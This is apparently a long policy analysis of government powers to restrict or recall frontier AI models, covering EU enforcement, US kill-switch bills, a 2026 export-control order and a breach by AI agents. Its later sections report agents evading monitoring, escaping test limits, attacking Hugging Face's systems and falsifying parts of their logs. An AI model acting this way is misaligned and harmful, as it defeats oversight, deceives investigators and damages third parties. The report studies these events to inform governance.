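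Several safeguards slow the process down. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it uses each power. If the provider offers during talks about measures to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case. Providers normally have at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, unless the matter is urgent. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

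The Act sets no expiry date for a restriction or recall, and it does not expressly let the Commission halt a training run. Its market measures apply only in Europe. If the company in the hospital case withdrew its model from the EU but kept selling it in the United States, an attacker there could still use it against a hospital in Paris.

### The first European requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose ("GPAI") models, discusses them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He infers that the office expects providers to have worked out whether their models count as general-purpose or systemic-risk, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Providers of systemic-risk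 models also had to answer questions about their additional duties under Article 55.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall") (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers. One set of questions concerned safety and security, and the other copyright and transparency. Most recipients had not yet been in informal contact with the office. The Commission has not disclosed whether Anthropic or OpenAI received a request, so the number of requests is a poor measure of how closely it is watching the most capable models.

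In September the Commission began to talk about its strongest powers, saying that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said this on September 11 when a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had confirmed on September 5 that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and the Commission said on September 7 that the company had filed an incident report. On September 11, researchers also described an earlier attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

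Cornelißen thinks the Commission has not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. But Regnier was describing what the law allows, and he announced no proceeding. A fine for late reporting seems more likely than a recall. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the wiki weeks before the company confirmed it. Regnier declined to say when the report had arrived.

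The known steps since then are milder. By September 10, the EU's cybersecurity agency had begun testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By December 2, Mätzler reports, the AI Office had opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, and had appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Nothing public suggests that the Commission has restricted or recalled a model.

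### Five American proposals

The United States has only proposals for a dedicated power of this kind. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) is a House bill from Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas). The FRONTIER Act, which would also create the licensed verifiers described earlier, has a section on emergency orders. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that three senators were negotiating another bill in September. Anthropic wrote a draft that Politico published on October 16, and ARI included an emergency power in its blueprint.

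| Proposal | Trigger | Proof | Who decides | How long | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident has occurred outside testing | No standard stated | Secretary of homeland security | No limit | Secretary reconsiders; appeals court |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Secretary of commerce | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Agency hearing; federal courts |
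| Senate draft | Model judged unsafe | Not public | Government, with details under negotiation | Not public | Federal court |
| Anthropic draft | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | Court decides without deference to the government | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Term of the court's order | Court rules before any order takes effect |
| ARI blueprint | Present or imminent severe harm | Substantial evidence | Senior officials named in the law | 72 hours unless the government goes to court | Fast court ruling, then appeals |

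The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company sells access and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance through an audit or inspection.

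The bill's trigger is very broad, because a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend meets the definition of a loss of control even if it poses no risk. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes a loss of control more narrowly, as a "risky action" that the developer did not intend. Hiding an action from a monitoring mechanism also counts as an incident. Zhang found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2 percent of coding sessions. At that rate, a service with a million sessions a day could have 20,000 reportable incidents daily. An order must be proportionate to the incident, which should prevent a shutdown over a trivial one, but officials would still have thousands of possible grounds for acting.

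The trigger is also too narrow in some cases. It would not cover the hospital model before release, because having a dangerous ability does not count as an incident. It might not have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill excludes "structured testing" and covers systems offered to others. Officials could reply that the test was no longer controlled once the agent escaped, but a bill written in response to such incidents should not depend on that argument.

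A company that defied a shutdown order could owe $20 million a day in fines. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from the model would lose more than the fine each day by obeying, so the fine is a weak deterrent for the largest developers. However, the attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, and judges can punish anyone who disobeys a court order. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine is lower, at $10 million per violation per day, but a deliberate violation would also be a crime.

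An order under the Kill Switch Act has no end date. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which has no deadline for ruling. The FRONTIER Act requires more of the government. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, each order must state its basis and what the developer must do to end it, and the secretary must justify it at a hearing if the developer asks for one. The act also applies to more of a company's work, since it covers development and internal use.

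Anthropic's draft bill would put a judge in control from the start. *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that for a model to be suspended, the risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, and reach the same scale of death, injury or damage as under California's SB 53. No other agency or official could suspend a model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim argues that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

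The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of not intervening. In the earlier calculation, that would be like counting the $300 million cost of a three-day halt but not the $10 billion attack. A judge would probably consider the attack anyway, since the government has to prove the risk, but the draft gives the company a clearer argument.

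Anthropic has said that it will rewrite the draft's wording on state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, who says the text translates its existing policy ideas for a few congressional offices and does not include everything it would like to see in law. Mowshowitz replies that a draft bill also shows what its author would settle for. Still, there is a reasonable argument for going to court first, because a company can lose customers within hours of a mistaken order, and winning an appeal months later does not bring them back.

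ARI's version is meant to combine speed with an early check. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. If it had, the order would continue until the court ruled or a further fixed period ran out. Officials with a weak case could therefore keep a model offline for longer than 72 hours by filing on time. ARI does not specify the length of the further period, which could matter more than the 72-hour limit.

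Less is known about the Senate draft. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block some releases. Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the talks on the draft. When Stan described the talks in mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

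### After the November elections

None of the five proposals has become law. The Kill Switch Act is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18, so if the bill fails this year, he will help set the agenda of the new Democratic majority. According to Broadband Breakfast, he is also drafting a broader bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

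The FRONTIER Act's sponsors may be changing their approach to the states. A summary that Representative Trahan released on November 19 describes a version that would keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal rules do and override only weaker ones. As of late November, she had not published the revised bill text. Leadership of the Senate talks is set to change because Thune and Cruz lose their majority in January. Anthropic's draft and ARI's blueprint are still proposals that a member of Congress would have to adopt.

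### The case for a standing power

ARI argues that a threat may develop faster than regulators can write rules. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would give officials 180 days to write its main regulations. Models' time horizons would roughly triple in that time if they keep growing at their current pace. A regulator with only fixed standards could face a model that passed every required test but was dangerous in a way nobody had thought to test for.

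Supporters also want companies to be able to carry out a shutdown order. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who points out that no law guarantees developers can shut down a malfunctioning system. This is a good argument for requiring the capability, even for people who distrust the officials who might use it, because a company may need to shut down its own system in an emergency.

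The government can also intervene without a dedicated statute, as it did with export controls in June. The technology writer Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that Anthropic had good reason to think it could release Fable 5 without explicit permission, because the president's recent order disclaimed any licensing requirement. A statute with a clear trigger would make intervention more predictable, but it would limit officials only if it also barred them from using older powers. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by making its emergency orders the only federal means of restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, though an official could still use another power by citing a different reason.

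### Error, favoritism and lost services

False alarms would be common if dangerous models were rare. Suppose officials examine 50 models a year and only one is dangerous enough to stop. If their tests identify a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 10 percent of the time, they should expect 0.9 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones a year, so about five of every six alarms would be false. This supports ARI's combination of a brief order and a quick hearing over an order with no end date. It is not a reason to ignore alarms, since missing the one dangerous model could be disastrous.

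Political favoritism is a realistic concern. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how the administration sought to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon put its models to "all lawful use". At the same time, other officials were trying to expand the government's access to one of those models. An official who could shut down a model might use the threat to win a contract dispute. Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* quotes the Abundance Institute, a group that favors rapid technological progress, calling such authority "ripe for abuse no matter the administration".

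Courts can restrain this kind of pressure. Federal judge Rita Lin blocked the designation with a preliminary injunction on March 26, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. But judges need to see the reasons for an order to review it properly. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the June export controls took two models offline without public explanation, and sees a danger to free speech. The FRONTIER Act's written findings would help explain such orders. The Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress but not a public one.

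A shutdown also harms people who depend on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses. A hospital, for example, might summarize patient records with the same model that an attacker uses to plan a break-in. The Kill Switch Act directs officials writing the rules to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving essential services to an earlier version. In the hospital case, disabling the model's ability to help plan break-ins would protect patients better than a full shutdown, if the developer could separate that ability from the model's other skills.

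Customers can prepare too. Cornelißen advises companies to build software that lets them switch models by changing a setting, and to rehearse switching to a second provider or a model on their own servers. A regulator could stop a model with less hesitation if most of the model's important users had done this. But a backup with the same dangerous ability would also be available to attackers, so officials would have to check what else was on the market before expecting that stopping the model would reduce the risk.

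## What happened when Washington forced two models offline?

In June 2026 the US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market for 18 days. It used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign rivals. No federal statute gives officials a dedicated power to stop a model, so this case is the best evidence of how they intervene without one.

### The order of June 12

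Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding and fixing security flaws.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

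Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models kept running. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it would comply but disagreed that a narrow flaw justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and now co-chair of the president's science council, gave the government's side the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to act. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much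 of its computing power. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) also includes claims from unnamed sources on each side.

| Disputed point | Officials and their sources | Anthropic and its sources |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the flaw? | It opened up the full hacking ability of Mythos | It exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models also find |
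| What did the government ask for? | Fix the flaw or withdraw the model | Withdraw Fable within 90 minutes, with no details of the problem |
| How did Anthropic respond? | It brushed off the concern and refused | It never refused, and reached the White House within 15 minutes |

The two accounts of the refusal could describe the same phone calls. A company with 90 minutes and no details might ask for evidence and believe it is cooperating, while officials take the request as a refusal. Without a record of the calls, outsiders cannot tell whether this happened.

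Officials also gave more than one reason for the order. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor's source mentioned a suspicion that a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the flaw. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official gave Axios a third reason, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses.

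These reasons call for different remedies. Anthropic could fix a flaw in its safeguards, or vet its partners more strictly if one had leaked access, but it could not speed up the government's work on government networks. Sacks wrote that "the ball is in Anthropic's court", which was true only if the flaw was the real reason.

### The public evidence

Nearly all the public technical evidence came from Anthropic's side. The company asked Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had held two government advisory roles, to review the report by Amazon's researchers. According to Kahn (2026) in Fortune, Moussouris found the bypass simple, but thought that it unlocked ordinary defensive work and that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix it without making the model worse for defenders.

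On June 30, Anthropic published its own tests in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which showed that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company also disclosed that in one case Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which its first statement had not mentioned. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the freely available Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

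If these results are right, the flaw added little to what attackers could already do. However, Anthropic chose the models and ran the tests itself, and the comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Fox Business reports that five other companies also found a workaround, but officials have not published evidence that any of them unlocked more than Amazon did.

The disagreement over severity may be partly about how to define it. After the order, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a common scale for such flaws with four criteria: how far the flaw takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. On Anthropic's account, this flaw would score low on the first two. But a simple technique is easy to discover, so an official who cared most about ease of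 discovery could reasonably have been more worried.

Seeking an outside opinion may have hurt the company. Kahn relays a claim by an unnamed source, first reported by Axios, that the choice of Moussouris made the dispute worse because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". If that is true, it sets a bad precedent for independent checking, since developers would have to consider a reviewer's politics as well as competence.

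### How the order ended

Lutnick eased the restrictions on June 26. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed off the market, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. That order makes sense only because the government had approved Mythos 5's users one by one.

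On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), he cited in his letter Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. He reserved the right to restore the license requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

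Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, to stop the reported technique. The company says the filter blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Moussouris was therefore wrong that nobody could close the hole, but right that closing it would hinder defenders.

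Even an accurate filter can interrupt many legitimate requests. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of a million daily debugging requests are attacks, and that the filter catches 99 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other requests. It would stop 99 attacks and interrupt about 10,000 legitimate requests.

The gain in safety is less clear. Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities, according to the company's own tests. Anthropic reports that CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's findings are not public, so it is hard to know what the government thought the original safeguards lacked.

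### The legal basis

The order rested on four steps:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology that matters to national security, and set interim controls on emerging technology.
2. Under the department's regulations, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.
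3. BIS can impose that requirement with an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a license. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. BIS has sent such letters to Nvidia about chip sales to China, according to HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm.
4. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawful permanent residents are exempt.

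The second step is strained because the rule concerns particular countries, while the order covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it finds no precedent for using that worry to justify a worldwide requirement.

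The fourth step is weaker still, because a customer who uses a model remotely gets only answers, not the weights or the source code, and so may not receive any "technology". BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

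Commerce could reply that heavy use lets a rival copy a model's abilities through distillation, in which a developer puts a huge number of questions to someone else's model and trains its own on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this probably would not persuade a court. The deemed-export rule excludes finished programs, even though programmers can sometimes work backward from them to the source code. If that risk does not make a finished program controlled technology, the risk of distillation probably does not make access to a model controlled technology either.

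Another theory treats the model's answers as the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds this theory arguable, but a ban on all access would then depend on showing that Anthropic's filters did not work. The letter restricted the models themselves and identified no controlled item that their answers would help build.

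An order limited to the weights would have been much easier to justify. It would have restricted Anthropic's foreign employees but not its customers, so it would not have taken Fable off the market.

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion, a legal technology startup with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the order a week later. Courts often dismiss challenges to orders that no longer apply, but Lutnick's right to reimpose the controls gives Legion a reason to continue.

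### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026).

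OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview to government-approved organizations, about 20 of them according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. It had accepted the limit as the fastest way to a wide release.

CAISI then tested the model further, with OpenAI's technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had cleared the company to release the model. GPT-5.6 went on general sale on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began.

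This intervention did less damage than the one against Anthropic because nobody lost a tool they were already using. But it is also harder to contest, because when a company accepts a request, its customers have almost nothing to take to court. Legion, by contrast, could challenge a letter that cited particular laws.

### Licensing without a statute

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the administration now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. Those are the functions of a licensing authority, but Congress has not created one, and the president's June 2 executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing. The center worries that a president could secretly play favorites, by giving one political party early access to a powerful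 model before an election or by delaying a company while its competitor went ahead.

Transformer accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but objects that officials acted after the release, without an agreed threshold for danger, and against Anthropic, which they were already fighting over military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to the suspicion that this dispute influenced the order by celebrating it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

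The administration denies that it licenses models. After the report that the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for release, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. Testing and meetings are voluntary. Sacks said that the government had issued the order against Anthropic "reluctantly" and that people who linked it to the earlier disputes were wrong.

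Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). BIS did not seek agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications, because an "is informed" letter does not require it. Kessler expected some more formal rules but doubted that more regulation meant more security.

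The strongest argument for the administration's action is urgency. If officials believed that a tool for serious cyberattacks was available to anyone, waiting for Congress would have been irresponsible. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate. The controls also ended within three weeks.

The claim that the system is voluntary is much weaker. According to S&P Global, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler answered that BIS could restrict the spread of a model whose developer did not follow the June order's process, and that the industry now knew this. Lutnick's own description of the Fable talks also undercuts the denial. He wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable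 5 export restrictions* (2026).

Licensing by private letter also leaves other developers unsure what standard applies to them. On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published. They asked whether the ability that worried officials was unique to Anthropic, whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and what would get the order lifted. They also asked whether the department had followed the notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technology. Among the signers, Jay Obernolte sponsors the FRONTIER Act and Ted Lieu sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act.

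Officials demanded Fable's withdrawal over a flaw that Anthropic could reproduce on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale. They may have had a good reason to treat the two models differently, but developers who don't know that reason can't tell how strong their own safeguards have to be.

### Who lost access

The order took effect within hours, and while it lasted, nobody outside Anthropic could use either model. This would have been impossible if the company had published the weights. The order was also far broader than its legal purpose of excluding foreigners, since it cut off Americans too.

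Defenders lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. About 100 security professionals, from companies including Nvidia, Adobe and Google, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that attackers could still use other models, including Chinese ones. If those models were nearly as good, neither attackers nor defenders lost much from the order. But switching is harder for many companies, which can use only approved tools, than for criminals, who can use whatever works.

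Governments abroad lost access too. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, and the order took it away days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain asked for an exemption, and a source close to Trump put its chances at zero. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* describes British hospitals and financial firms losing Fable without warning. Fable had been public for only three days, so few could have relied on it heavily. The same order against a model in use for a year would have done much more harm.

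The restriction also affected people who make models safer. Chatham House points out that limits on foreign access shut out safety institutes in allied countries, which weakens the shared evidence about what the models can do. The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models for two weeks. Rozenshtein had warned that a control on the weights might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

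HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. With that information, Anthropic could obey a similar order by blocking only foreign nationals. American customers would keep access, but officials might then issue such orders more readily, because American voters would hardly notice them.

The UK AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving the institute early access, although it gave access to similar US organizations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The report prompted fears of growing protectionism among American developers. The institute later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

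## How is the ability to intervene measured?

Several scorecards measure transparency, but no established index appears to measure a government's ability to intervene in frontier AI. Anyone assessing that ability has to combine measures of its components, and most of those components have little data.

| Part | What to measure | Data so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Share of serious incidents that a legal power covers | Incomplete lists of incidents |
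| Time to act | Hours or days at each stage | One detailed timeline, from the Hugging Face break-in |
| Staff and skills | People, expertise and computing budget | Some headcounts, little on skills |
| Execution | Share of running copies that an order stops, and how fast | Companies' own accounts |
| Reversal | Time to restore service, and what is lost for good | The June order against Anthropic |
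| Errors | Needless stops and missed dangers | Too few cases to calculate a rate |

Combining these parts into a single score would be misleading, because a failure in one can make the others ineffective. A regulator with broad powers and plenty of staff still cannot stop a model if it cannot find every copy.

### Reach

One way to measure a law's reach is to count how many known incidents it would have covered. California's SB 53 does badly on this test. According to Mission Local, it covered neither the Hugging Face break-in nor the incidents that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed.

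The public list of incidents is also incomplete. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If so, a count based on public incidents would have missed about two-thirds of them.

Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the EU's AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so the Commission might struggle to apply the Act to that model. OpenAI would find it harder to claim the exemption for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and had gone on general sale two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

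### Time to act

Intervention has five stages: detection, reporting, assessment, decision and execution. Timing each one separately shows where a faster response would help most.

| Stage | What happened in the Hugging Face case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Agents got into Hugging Face's systems on July 11, and OpenAI linked them to the attack on July 20 | 9 days |
| Reporting | OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 | 1 day |
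| Assessment | OpenAI and outside investigators published their findings on August 26 | 37 days after the link |
| Decision | California sued on November 16 | 119 days after the link |
| Execution | No government order; OpenAI shut down the last known version of the research model on July 29 | 9 days after the link |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and had already reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

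OpenAI had received warnings well before July 11. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had gained control of an internal system. They took it offline and made repairs, and cybersecurity testing resumed on July 7.

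OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the July 5 response did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. Counting from late May, OpenAI took about 55 days to understand what was happening. A regulator that measured only the time between the attack and its discovery would miss most of that delay.

OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring flags worrying behavior. It also aims for staff to pause the activity in the most serious cases unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default in June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate knowing what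 to look for, so an unannounced test by an outsider would be better evidence.

Accounts differ on when European authorities found out. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, "EU AI regulation enters the 'substantive enforcement' stage"). But Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official as saying that both companies had informed the Commission before their incidents became public. Both accounts could be true if the Commission did not tell Parliament. The Commission cannot have had much notice, however, because OpenAI made the link only a day before it published.

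The Commission also declined to say when OpenAI had reported its agents' use of the Austrian wiki. Publishing the date of each report would let outsiders check for delays and would reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that the state laws require incident reports to include little more than a date and a brief summary. They would want reports to include how long the company took to detect the breach, how long it took to contain it, and whether it had seen similar behavior before. For incidents that need a fast response, they suggest a simple notice first and a full report once the company has dealt with the problem.

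### Assessing the break-in

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate. Three researchers spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by roughly 1,200 agents and concludes that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

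OpenAI (2026) said in its post of July 21 that the models had been trying to steal the answers to a test. METR later found that the models already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. An official who had to act in July would have relied on the wrong explanation. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records it examined, so investigators cannot assume that a company's logs are accurate.

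OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 to July 13, which excluded the warnings in May. Its own response to the incident was also out of scope, and it could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing. It acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some drafting and editing choices. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents.

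A government with investigative powers could look into the excluded questions, but The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. Regulators may therefore need to impose a short pause before they know the cause.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

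It also seeks $2,500 for each proven violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total for both defendants would be only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. Even so, the court order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

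*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. The warnings in May and June partly support him, because they showed that agents were escaping their limits, though not necessarily that they would attack another company. An OpenAI spokesman told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

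A lawsuit can establish responsibility and force lasting changes, but it is too slow to contain an attack that lasts two and a half days. The June order against Anthropic took effect within hours, which shows that governments can act quickly once they decide to. In the Hugging Face case, a faster decision would have helped little unless someone had also understood the warnings sooner.

### Staff and skills

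The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In June the Commission said that more than 40 of the office's more than 140 staff worked in its AI safety unit. The two unit figures may count different groups. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

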